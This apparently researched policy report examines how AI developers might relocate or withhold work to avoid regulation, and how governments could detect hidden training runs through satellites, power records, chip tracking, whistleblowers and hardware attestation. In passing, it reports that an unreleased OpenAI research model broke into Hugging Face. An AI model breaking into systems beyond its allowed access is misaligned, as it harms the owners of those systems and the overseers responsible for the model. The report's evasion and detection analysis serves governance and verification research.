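Data centres are the moves most easily explained by motives other than avoiding regulation. In *The Compute Coalition*, a 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment, Phillips Robins modelled what drives returns on data centres and concluded that the time it takes to get electricity matters most, with energy prices and tax incentives secondary. A new data centre in a lightly regulated country is therefore weak evidence of regulatory arbitrage unless its timing or customers suggest an attempt to avoid a particular rule.

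### A model of the choice

In *AI regulation*, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold treat regulation as a game between governments and companies. A government usually begins with a rule for conduct on its own territory, where it can easily detect and punish violations. A company can then comply, withdraw from the market, or evade the rule by moving an activity to a country with weaker rules while still hoping to supply customers in the original one. If companies evade the rule, the government can tolerate it or extend its law to conduct abroad.

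Google Books is their example of successful evasion. Google scanned the books in the United States, where it could rely on the fair-use defence in copyright law, and European users could still search the results. Governments can respond, however. After a court ruled that Microsoft need not give the FBI emails stored in European data centres, Congress passed the CLOUD Act of 2018, which required US companies to hand over data wherever they keep it.

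Evading regulation is harder for a business that depends on large physical assets a state can seize, and easier for one that sells something digital. Frontier AI has both features, because training a model takes buildings full of chips but the finished weights are a file that anyone can copy. Lancieri and colleagues consider evasion relatively rare even among digital companies, partly because companies expect governments to respond.

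The game changes once governments compete with one another. A country with weak rules can attract companies and share in their gains through jobs and exports, while other countries bear the harm. Larger countries can answer by extending their own laws abroad, but if several do so, companies face conflicting duties and have to build a separate product for each market. Governments therefore trade the risk of arbitrage against the risk of fragmentation. The result depends on how far their preferences differ and how much companies save by selling one product everywhere. Lancieri and colleagues describe four possible outcomes:

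- Multiple local regimes, in which countries keep their own rules and accept some arbitrage. Consumer protection works this way.
- International harmonisation, in which governments align their rules because the differences have become too expensive, as competition authorities partly did for mergers.
- Unilateral imposition, often called the Brussels effect, in which companies adopt one large market's strict rule everywhere. After the EU required USB-C chargers, Apple put them on iPhones worldwide.
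- Fragmentation, in which each government insists on its own rules whatever the cost, and some companies leave. Google and Meta left China rather than accept its requirements.

Lancieri and colleagues expect AI regulation to be fragmented, with occasional cooperation inside clubs of like-minded states. Their model rests only on selected historical cases, so officials cannot use it to estimate how likely a given company is to move. Their assumption that training data would replace chips as the main bottleneck has also held up poorly, since in November 2026 the US government was still writing rules to keep chips from Chinese developers.

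They do identify one case where moving may help a developer under the AI Act. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but it is unsettled whether that law covers training outside the EU. A developer could train elsewhere and sell in the EU, much as Google scanned books in one place and displayed them in another. Most of the Act's other duties apply to a model on the EU market wherever it was trained.

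### Models withheld from Europe

Withholding a model from a market leaves better evidence than the other moves, because release dates are public. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the AI policy research centre GovAI, covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. It compares availability in the EU and UK with availability in the United States, and uses public sources to judge the most likely reason for each difference. It finds that 11% of the releases reached the EU late or not at all, compared with 7% for the UK.

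Those shares come to about 41 and 26 releases, which add up to nearly the 68 cases in the dataset, so GovAI seems to count a model twice if it was delayed in both markets. It attributes 56 of the 68 cases, or 82%, mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. Data protection law was the main obstacle, especially where companies had trained on personal data. Image, audio and video features faced more obstacles than text.

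The UK and the EU have broadly similar data protection laws, so the gap between 11% and 7% needs another explanation. GovAI thinks EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applies to language models. The rates also depended on the company, even though all four faced the same laws. Meta had the highest rates, delaying or withholding about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK.

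Only one of the delays affected the model that ranked highest at the time, Claude 3 Opus. Its web app reached the EU 71 days late, though software developers there could use the model from the start. Delays became less common over the years, and GovAI found none among public releases in the first five months of 2026. GovAI suggests that US national security policy may now be the greater barrier for Europeans, since American export controls led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June.

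GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything, but its data were unlikely to show such an effect. The Act's duties for general-purpose models applied only in the last ten months of the period studied, and regulators could not impose fines until after it ended. A developer that ignored the Act in 2025 may well delay a model because of it in 2027.

The sample is also limited to four large American companies with plenty of lawyers. It leaves out Chinese and European developers, small companies and Apple, which Lancieri and colleagues list with Meta among companies that have kept new AI models out of Europe. GovAI calls its attributions tentative, and a company that dislikes a law has a reason to blame it for a delay. Release dates are also weak evidence of use. *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) opens by saying that the rules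 are stalling AI adoption, but GovAI did not measure adoption.

John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, told Markeviciute that policymakers should count delays as a drawback when they design AI rules. That is reasonable, but some delays presumably gave companies time to fix a real privacy problem, and the study does not estimate that benefit. Officials concerned with dangerous systems should also consider that a model withheld from Europe can still do harm there. An agent running on it in California can break into a European server, just as OpenAI's unreleased research model broke into Hugging Face.

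### Computing power abroad

The clearest case of compute moving to escape a rule involves Chinese companies and US export controls. As the controls tightened in the early 2020s, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose rapidly among importers of the most advanced American chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Chinese companies could not lawfully buy those chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in a neighbouring country. Demand fell in China and rose in nearby countries, as one would expect from arbitrage.

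Estimates of how much of its AI compute China reaches remotely vary. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts remote access at about a fifth of China's AI compute in November 2026, and at a third of the compute that could train the most advanced models. In April, using an earlier model, ChinaTalk had estimated more than a third of the total. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated 24% for the end of 2026 and 31% for the end of 2027, as iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026) reports. The institute acknowledges that the share is hard to measure because cloud companies rarely reveal their customers. These estimates show that remote access is large, but they are too imprecise to detect a shift of a few percentage points after a new rule.

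BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, responded with an interim rule in November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 Nvidia H100 chips, a small cluster. The control can also apply to chips already abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a foreign data centre may need authorisation if it starts using its existing chips for such customers.

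This is the final step in the model of Lancieri and colleagues, in which a government extends its law after companies have evaded it. BIS took about three years to reach it. In October 2023 it had banned exports to third countries "for an entity" with Chinese headquarters, without saying whether the ban covered renting out computing time. BIS now maintains that it always did. ChinaTalk points out that the new rule does not yet cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could rent chips in Virginia, and that it exempts compute used only for commercial recommender systems.

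It is less clear how far this applies to AI safety laws. Chinese companies moved because they could not otherwise get the chips, which is a far stronger motive than avoiding the cost of writing a safety framework. A developer that moved its training runs out of the EU but kept selling there would gain little, except perhaps on copyright. A company based in San Francisco probably still falls under SB 53 if it trains in Texas. Developers can therefore escape a rule about the location of chips quite quickly by moving their compute, but moving it does not free them from rules about their products or conduct.

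### Whether a frontier company could leave the United States

No frontier company has tried to leave the United States, so the question is what the government could do if one tried. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, argues that the president could easily stop a company from leaving so completely that it escaped American leverage. Such a company would have to take its chips, staff, money and intellectual property with it.

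The Export Administration Regulations cover advanced chips, and moving them out of the United States counts as an export even if nobody sells them. The president can also use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to block transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest, if there is an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Such an order could freeze funds and stop a transfer of model weights. The government can use either power without a vote in Congress, and violators can go to prison.

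A company could not evade these powers in secret. Redwood Research notes that smugglers typically move a few thousand chips at a time, while a frontier company would need to move millions, along with hundreds or thousands of employees. If the company abandoned its American chips and started again elsewhere, the US government could threaten to cut off chipmakers' access to US equipment and software if they supplied it. Any bank that wanted to keep doing business in the United States would also have to refuse the company, so it would struggle even to pay salaries.

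A company might try to avoid this confrontation by building up data centres abroad for years before it left. Redwood concedes that it found no good estimates of where each frontier company's compute is, but newer national figures support its case. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. That leaves roughly 18% for the rest of the world, a quarter of the American amount. Epoch AI also estimates that five US companies held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so a developer that moved abroad might well end up renting compute from a US company.

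The November rule both helps and hurts Redwood's argument. It shows that US controls can apply to chips in foreign buildings, but this one concerns customers from China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The US would need a separate rule to cover a developer that moved to Canada. The same regulation requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes an exclusion for buyers with US headquarters, subject to reporting. An American developer can therefore still expand in those countries fairly freely. It would presumably lose the exclusion if it moved its headquarters abroad, which is when it would most need new chips.

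Another objection is that a government willing to let Nvidia sell chips widely might also let a developer leave. Redwood replies that chip exports earn money for American companies and spread dependence on American technology, while a departing developer would take its profits with it. The government can also tighten chip exports later, but could hardly force a company to come back. This reply is convincing for a hostile exit but less convincing for a slow one, in which each new foreign data centre looks like a success for American exports. Redwood answers that officials would eventually notice and react, but that depends on who is in office.

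The legal case is also untested. A company's decision to move to an allied country is not obviously a threat from abroad, and the courts have ruled against tariffs that President Trump imposed under the emergency act. Redwood answers that tariffs are taxes, whereas blocking a transaction is the kind of restriction the act was written for. That seems right, but a wealthy company could still fight it in court for months.

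Even if Redwood is entirely correct, its argument applies only to the federal government's hold on these companies, because a developer can move from California to Texas without exporting anything. The conclusion is also rather unwelcome for European officials, since it means the largest developers will stay in a country where the Commission cannot send inspectors or seize assets on its own authority.

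### Small developers

Redwood's reasoning depends on a developer being large and well known, so it doesn't apply to small developers such as the six-person firm that fine-tunes a powerful model with 10²² FLOP. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that in practice, so eight chips would finish the job in about 36 days. The firm could rent them in almost any country, and its founders could probably move abroad without press coverage.

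Small clusters also fall below the new US threshold for remote access. On the same assumptions, 760 H100s would need a little over a year to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, where the EU presumes systemic risk, and more than ten years to reach the 10²⁶ FLOP set in the California and New York laws. The remote-access threshold therefore separates frontier training from everything else reasonably well, but it does nothing about a small team that starts from someone else's powerful model.

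Such a team can move easily but seldom needs to, because neither the AI Act nor SB 53 treats it as the model's developer. Relocation would matter more if legislators lowered the thresholds or directly regulated the removal of safeguards. Either change could drive away some small developers that laws on frontier companies don't cover.

### Argentina's offer

President Javier Milei of Argentina has made the most open bid to host AI that other countries might restrict. In the Financial Times in June 2026, he announced a law for "non-human corporations" run by AI agents. Bubola and Politi's *Javier Milei promociona a Argentina como un refugio sin reglas* reports that he told the UN General Assembly in September that Argentina was committed to not regulating AI preventively. In New York that week he also promised AI companies limited liability, according to El Mostrador's *Milei y su plan de crear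 un “laboratorio de impunidad artificial”* (2026).

The bill itself is more modest. It defines an automated company as one that does business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees for ordinary operations, as quoted in elDiarioAR's *El Gobierno oficializa la reforma societaria*. The company must pay for any damage those systems cause out of its own assets. A human administrator must oversee the company, and administrators who let an AI make decisions remain responsible for supervising the outcome, according to a Reuters analysis that CNA carried in July. Federico Sturzenegger, the minister for deregulation, told Bubola and Politi that the government had revised the draft to help it through Congress and that a human must bear final legal responsibility. The bill was still in committee in late September.

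As of July, no companies or investment commitments were connected to Milei's bill, a representative of the presidential spokesperson's office told Reuters. A corporate lawyer in Buenos Aires had, however, received more than a dozen inquiries about it. In October 2025, months before the bill, OpenAI and Sur Energy announced plans for an Argentine data centre costing up to $25 billion, but OpenAI had signed only a letter of intent. A separate tax incentive for large data centres still needed the Senate's approval when Bubola and Politi wrote.

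Argentina's bill would give developers little refuge from AI regulation. It changes Argentine company law, but an Argentine company that sells a model in the EU would have the same duties there as any other company. Lan Xuezhao, an investor in AI start-ups, told Reuters that founders worry most about computing power, chips and energy, and that the bill alone would not make Argentina a centre for AI. Argentina also has a fragile electricity grid and currency controls. A developer that wants light national rules can already find them in the United States, which also has most of the world's chips. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, summarising their work for the website ProMarket, describe Trump's January 2025 executive order as a possible invitation to regulatory arbitrage for the same reason.

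Limited liability could cause more trouble than the promise not to regulate. If an automated company with $20,000 in assets ran an agent that did $5 million of damage, the victims could recover at most 0.4% of their losses from the company. They could pursue the owners' personal wealth if the owners had acted intentionally. But Pablo Serdán, a lawyer consulted by the news agency EFE for a report carried by El Mostrador, expects intent to be hard to prove when an algorithm did the harm. Emiliano Kargieman, the entrepreneur who proposed the idea, had included insurance, a human committee with joint liability and an off switch, but the bill specifies none of these. Thinly funded companies are a problem everywhere, and an Argentine official told elDiarioAR that Wyoming, Vermont and the Marshall Islands already allow automated ones. But companies without staff are cheap to set up in large numbers.

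### Ireland as an earlier haven

Ireland is a useful comparison because its strategy worked. Lancieri and colleagues describe how it presented itself as a low-tax, low-regulation base inside the EU. Technology companies came, paid high salaries and raised Irish exports. This gave the government a reason to cut taxes and requirements further, while other member states bore much of the cost. Luxembourg and the Netherlands then matched some of Ireland's incentives. In their ProMarket summary, Lancieri and colleagues go further, saying that technology companies captured the Irish privacy regulator to prevent enforcement of EU data protection law. This is too strong as stated, because the regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023. However, it did so only after its counterparts in other EU countries required it to.

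Argentina can't give companies the main advantages that Ireland offered, which were access to the whole EU market and, for data protection, an Irish regulator to lead most cross-border cases against them. The AI Act also removes part of Ireland's advantage, because the Commission itself supervises general-purpose models. But national authorities will supervise most high-risk systems when the duties for those systems begin in December 2027, so EU countries could again compete to be the most accommodating regulator.

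The comparison with Ireland's history is also a better guide to where AI companies will register subsidiaries than to where they will train models. A company can book profits in another country with a few contracts and a small office, but training a frontier model requires power stations and chips that the US government controls.

### Threats to leave

Redwood says frontier companies have tried to use relocation as a bargaining chip, but concludes that they cannot because they are unable to leave the United States. A threat to leave still works if legislators believe it, though, and companies can make other threats that are easier to carry out, such as moving to another state, building the next data centre elsewhere or keeping a product out of the market.

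The evidence that such pressure has weakened laws is suggestive at best. Lancieri and colleagues write that technology companies used the innovation race to press Governor Newsom into vetoing SB 1047 in 2024. Newsom said he vetoed it because it neglected smaller models, and neither account shows that any company would have left had he signed it. Apple and Meta did withhold models in Europe, blaming unpredictable regulation, but doing so meant giving up European customers for those products.

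When a company threatens to move, an official can ask where it would get its chips, who would own them and whether it would keep selling in the official's territory. If it would keep selling there, a law that applies to sales will still cover it. A threat to withhold a product is more credible, and GovAI's figures give a rough idea of how often large companies have carried out such threats under data protection law. Nobody yet has comparable figures for the period since the Commission gained the power to issue fines under the AI Act.

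## Finding hidden training runs and data centres

A developer that cannot escape a law by moving might hide its work instead. The European Commission normally learns of a large training run when the developer notifies it, so if a company said nothing, the Commission would have to discover the run itself. Most research on detection deals with a harder case, in which a government that has agreed with others to limit AI hides a project from them. Companies have fewer ways to hide their work, so methods that would catch a government should generally catch a company too.

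### The physical traces of a training run

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. The chips use a great deal of electricity and turn nearly all of it into heat, so the site needs a large power supply and cooling equipment. Someone also has to buy the chips and keep them running. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) uses Meta's Llama 3 to show how much maintenance a large run needs. Over 54 days of training on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours.

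A 90-day training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California and New York, needs about 32,000 H100 chips. This assumes that each chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, or 3.1 × 10²¹ over the 90 days. At 1.4 kW for each chip and its share of the networking and cooling, the site draws 45 MW. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP over the same period needs 3,200 chips and 4.5 MW. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling, lists two cases with a manufacturer's price of about $25,000 per H100. At that price, the hardware for the larger run would cost about $800 million.

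With newer chips, the same training run would need a smaller site and less power. By Epoch AI's figures, one Nvidia B200 does the work of about 2.5 H100s, so the run would need about 13,000 B200s. At roughly 2 kW each, they would draw 26 MW. Epoch AI reports Nvidia's claim that its latest design, Rubin, delivers 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of the B200's generation. If that held for training, the run would need only about 5 MW, though manufacturers tend to quote such gains for favourable workloads.

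The largest known AI data centres are far bigger than any of this. Some American sites are growing to a gigawatt (1,000 MW), a milestone Epoch AI uses to compare how fast companies build. A gigawatt site full of H100s could finish the 10²⁶ run in about four days. A developer willing to take a year instead of 90 days would need only about 8,000 H100s and 11 MW.

### Satellites and electricity

Governments can photograph a site from space without asking permission. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends using such images as an independent check on building permits and company announcements. The best evidence on the limits of satellite images comes from Joshua Clymer's program for spotting data centres in them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the program found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four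 below that size. The sample was small, and intelligence agencies may well do better.

The program has this limit because small data centres have the same cooling equipment as many ordinary buildings. The table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's figures for data centres of three sizes.

| Size in H100s | Power | Typical cooling | Data centres at least this large worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325, probably an undercount |
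| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | 10,000 to 30,000 |

10,000 H100s fit in a 2,000 m² building, where an array of cooling towers would look out of place. Only 3% of US commercial buildings up to about nine times that size have a cooling tower. Analysts looking for cooling towers would therefore probably notice an undisguised 45 MW site, but could easily miss a 4.5 MW one. If Nvidia's claim about Rubin is right, even a 10²⁶ FLOP training run could soon fit in a building they would miss.

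A photograph also doesn't show who is using the chips. Epoch AI maps data centres from public sources, and 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that AI companies' rental deals are sometimes secret. The map may also leave out many sites under 100 MW. The facilities Epoch AI has identified hold about 15% of the world's frontier AI chips, although it looked only for large facilities.

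Electricity records can also help identify a training site, since it draws nearly the same power day and night while most commercial buildings do not. Utilities already have these records, but a foreign government would need their cooperation or a way to spy on them. Cryptocurrency mines, refrigerated warehouses and some factories also draw steady power. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, some as large as 500 MW. A site with its own power plant might not appear in a utility's records.

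Heat is harder to judge. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, call infrared imaging particularly promising because the heat from chips is hard to mask. But they also list two ways to defeat it, building underground and cooling with a large body of water. Teague and colleagues asked whether a state could hide 100,000 H100s on the seabed, and found that satellites would be unlikely to notice the warmer water except where the sea is shallow and calm.

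Repairs would be a much bigger problem than heat for an undersea data centre, because technicians cannot reach a failed cable inside a sealed capsule. A data centre with 100,000 H100s would also need about 150 MW, compared with 240 kW for Microsoft's best-known underwater data centre. Construction would be conspicuous too. Only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which takes similar skills, and the world has about 60 cable-laying ships, most of them unsuitable for power cables. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would more probably hide a data centre underground or disguise it as a factory. Their analysis is a reason to worry less about the sea, but it does not cover these more likely hiding places.

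### Counting chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips instead of searching for secret buildings. Chips come from very few factories. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors. Three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that these chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at these companies could in principle count every new chip and follow it to a declared data centre.

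No government is known to do this for the whole world, but researchers have started to, using public data. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI figures that trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier chips to the companies that own them. They expect that most of the rest could also be traced, leaving about a million unaccounted for. A million H100s could do about 30 of the 10²⁶ runs at once. Most of the untraced chips probably belong to ordinary small companies, so the figure is better treated as a rough upper limit on hidden compute than as an estimate.

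As chip production grows, chips become harder to track. Broadcom, which makes AI chips for Google, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Losing track of 1.6% of those shipments would leave enough compute unaccounted for to do a 10²⁶-FLOP training run. Chips made in China are a smaller gap for now. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, but foreign inspectors have no access to its factories.

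### What smuggling shows about tracking

US export controls are the closest thing to a real test of chip tracking, and many chips have got past them. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, had earlier estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, close to Epoch AI's 169,000 for that year.

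Epoch AI reached its total in two ways. It added up the alleged cases, which come to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and scaled them up to account for undetected smuggling. It also multiplied the number of dealers in China by their likely sales. The results were 530,000 and 700,000, which agree fairly well, but both depend on guesses. The first assumes that investigators detect about a quarter of smuggling, a figure based partly on an analogy with tax evasion. Epoch AI considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible, and a 10% detection rate would give a total eight times larger than an 80% rate.

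Two cases make up most of the alleged total. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips to a front company that sent servers on to China. In the other, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 when it checked Megaspeed's data centres. Neither case is proven, and Epoch AI considers it possible that none of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China.

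Customs records also suggest large flows. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Comparing the two countries' records needs no new technology, but it can't show which servers contained restricted chips or where they ended up.

All these figures describe the period before the United States loosened its rules. Since January 2026 it has licensed some sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, and IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the new rule could permit up to a million chips. Smuggling may have fallen as a result. Smuggling chips into China also differs from running a covert project, because selling the chips is legal inside China and buyers need not hide them from their own government. But smuggling does show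 that a determined buyer could obtain 20 times as many chips as a 10²⁶ run requires, despite a system meant to prevent it.

### Money and people

Buying $800 million of hardware leaves financial records. Banks in many countries must already report suspicious transactions, and Wasil and colleagues propose that banks also flag large purchases of AI chips. Buyers can hide behind shell companies. A government spending its own money may not need a commercial bank, so financial records are more useful against companies and smugglers than against states.

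C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that studies illicit networks, used procurement, trade and ownership data to find 56 restricted chips at Chinese universities and 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. Together they were worth about $15 million, less than 1% of the value in the Supermicro case. The data revealed routes, such as chips bundled into larger contracts, but gave little indication of the total volume.

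Whistleblowers can report what satellites cannot see, including what a known data centre is training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to use. The AI Office already has a secure channel for reports. The US financial regulator pays informants 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information, and three people who exposed the misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch received $83 million.

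The value of these programmes depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. If a project had 500 staff and each independently had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year would be over 99%. But a government could pick people it trusted, tell most of them little and threaten the rest. Wasil and colleagues therefore suggest that inspectors regularly interview employees in person, so that a government cannot simply cut them off from outsiders.

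### Cloud customers and chip locations

A developer that rents its chips leaves almost no trace of its own, so the cloud company has to know its customers. Fortune (2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, trained AI models on Nvidia chips in data centres there, and planned to take the results home. Satellite images would have shown only an ordinary Malaysian data centre. Customer checks could reveal such a rental, but they work less well if the customer uses a front company or spreads the work over several providers. These checks are only partly in place today. The US rule of November 2026 gives foreign data centres a strong reason to find out which customers are Chinese, but it doesn't require anyone to check what those customers are training.

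Chips could also report where they are. In the method that Scher and Thiergart describe, servers in known places send a chip a message and time its signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the message was sent is at most 1,000 km away. Delaying the reply can make a chip seem farther away, but not closer, because the signal cannot travel faster than light. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's secret signing key, because another device can then reply in its place. Scher and Thiergart thought that chips would probably need better protection against tampering first. Older chips would need an extra processor to be tracked.

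### Inspections and hardware attestation

Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to check that none leave. This needs permission but no new technology, and Scher and Thiergart say it could start immediately. Nvidia's count at Megaspeed was a commercial version of such an inspection. The inspectors could tell that chips were missing but not where they had gone, which is the main weakness of inspections.

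An inspector also cannot tell by looking at a chip whether it is being used to answer customers' questions or to train a prohibited model. Hardware attestation is meant to solve this by having the chip, or a device attached to it, produce evidence of what the chip has computed. Baker and colleagues describe security features inside the chip, taps on the network cables between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. An inspector could then rerun part of the declared work on a trusted computer to check whether the results match. If the declared work accounts for all the computing time, none is left for a secret run.

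Most of this equipment doesn't exist yet in a form that would stop a government from cheating. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) describes a device that would record all the data going in and out of a cluster, using optical splitters so that neither side has to trust the other's processors. A small team of engineers would need a few months to build a demonstration model. Attestation, location checks and even a perfect recording device can make known chips trustworthy, but finding unknown ones still depends on the methods above.

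### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose an agency screens 2,000 sites, one of which is a hidden training site. Its method flags 90% of hidden sites and 5% of innocent ones. On average, it will flag 0.9 hidden sites and about 100 innocent ones, so each flagged site has about a 1% chance of being the hidden one. The figure of 2,000 sites is realistic, given the estimate of up to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW and the many mines and factories that resemble them.

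Combining methods makes false alarms much rarer. If three independent methods with the same error rates must all give an alarm, the hidden site will set off all three 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). An innocent site will do so only once in 8,000 times, which makes an average of 0.25 false alarms among the 1,999 innocent sites. Three alarms together are therefore about 75% likely to be right (0.73 divided by 0.98). However, the agency now misses the hidden site 27% of the time instead of 10%.

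The weak assumption here is that the three signals are independent. Satellite images, infrared and electricity records all respond to a building that uses a lot of power, so a cryptocurrency mine could set off all three. If just 20 of the 2,000 sites were mines of this kind, an alarm from all three would be right less than 4% of the time. Correct detections can also depend on each other, since moving a data centre underground would weaken both kinds of imaging. An agency would do better to combine a satellite image with unrelated evidence, such as missing chips or an informant's report. Even the chips and the report may not be fully independent of each other if the report led analysts to look for the missing chips.

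Smaller sites make everything worse. With 20,000 candidates instead of 2,000, the same three independent alarms would be right only 23% of the time.

### What is feasible, and when

Four of the main studies of verification reach conclusions that seem to conflict. Three have already been discussed, and the fourth is *Verification for International AI Governance*, a large 2025 report from Oxford University by Harack, Trager and colleagues.

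| Study | Usable now | Needs development | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | Satellites, whistleblowers, energy, customs and financial data | Chip location tracking and automatic reporting | No date |
| Scher and Thiergart | Inspections | Most other methods | Years, though under two for one device that could be added to existing chips |
| Baker and colleagues | Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence, to some extent | Chip features, network taps and sensors | Depends on research progress |
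| Harack and colleagues | Agreements to pool resources or share knowledge | Rules on what data centres compute | About five years of serious effort |

The sharpest difference is between Scher and Thiergart, who think many agreements could be verified even if states needed them very soon, and Harack and colleagues, who say that rules on data-centre computing are not verifiable today. They disagree less about technology than about how much access governments would accept. Scher and Thiergart assume strong political will and rely on intrusive inspections in place of equipment that doesn't exist yet. Harack and colleagues assume that militaries and intelligence agencies will use the same data centres and insist on secrecy, so inspectors need devices that reveal almost nothing beyond whether the rules are being followed. Both could be right. Governments might accept intrusive inspections after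 a frightening accident, and the devices could make inspections tolerable later.

The studies also differ on satellites. Wasil and colleagues count them among the main methods, while Baker and colleagues treat them as a supplement to more reliable ones. Clymer's results support Baker and colleagues' view for small sites. For large sites, the difference hardly matters as long as nobody relies on satellites alone.

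Koopmanschap and Barten later compared eight sets of proposals for international agreements, including those in all four of these studies. They found that the proposals focus more on controlling known chips than on finding hidden ones. They expect detection to fail first as the necessary amount of compute falls. They think unconcealed sites remain mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100s, but they cannot rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000. The 32,000 chips in the worked example fall inside that range.

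### How long a project could stay hidden

Published estimates concern the size of a covert project more than how long it would last. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, imagines a US–Chinese deal to slow AI down. Commenters on its post *Additional research for Plan A* quote its estimate that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without the United States having unambiguous evidence, if China started a year before the deal. The median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone finds them later. The group says its members had different intuitions and remain quite uncertain.

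That would be enough for more than 40 simultaneous runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. But the forecast is about a hypothetical agreement between two governments, so an official can learn little from it about a company hiding from a regulator.

If the chance of discovery is the same each month, the agency would need a monthly chance of 54% to have a 90% chance of catching a 90-day training run before it ends. If it could also catch the project during 15 months of building and buying beforehand, a monthly chance of 12% would be enough. Nobody knows the real monthly chance, but this difference is a strong argument for watching construction and chip purchases. Catching a project after training is much less useful, because by then someone may have copied the weights elsewhere.

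### Distributed and cheaper training

The calculations so far have assumed one large site. Developers can also divide a training run among many smaller sites, each working on part of the data and exchanging updates with the others. This is slower, because the internet carries far less data than the cables inside a data centre. Harack and colleagues nevertheless start from the deliberately pessimistic assumption that distributed training will soon lose very little efficiency. If so, inspectors would have to cover small data centres as well as large ones.

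MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) addresses this problem. MIRI, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI, had proposed registering every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. At 1.4 kW per chip, a site just under that limit would draw about 22 kW, far too little to detect by satellite. MIRI had also proposed a limit on connection speeds to stop anyone from linking many such sites into one training run, but one of its researchers studied the possibility in more depth and found that it was feasible anyway. The proposal already prohibited such training runs, but an inspector who found one small site would have had little reason to suspect that there were others.

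In response, MIRI proposed limiting each unregistered site's memory as well as its computing power. In its simulation, this nearly doubles the cost of a secret run and requires five times as many sites. MIRI now expects that a frontier-scale run would need tens of thousands of sites, each visited by technicians, and considers it highly unlikely that all the sites would stay secret.

The argument is plausible, since each site adds a landlord, an internet connection and a visitor who might talk. But the simulation extends published experiments to sizes nobody has tried, and the estimate of secrecy is a judgement about how people would behave. Scher and Thiergart suggest a more technical defence for chips that inspectors already know about. A small group of chips could have fast connections to one another but only a slow one to the outside, fast enough to send text to users but too slow to exchange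 training updates. That would stop known chips from joining a secret network, but not hidden ones.

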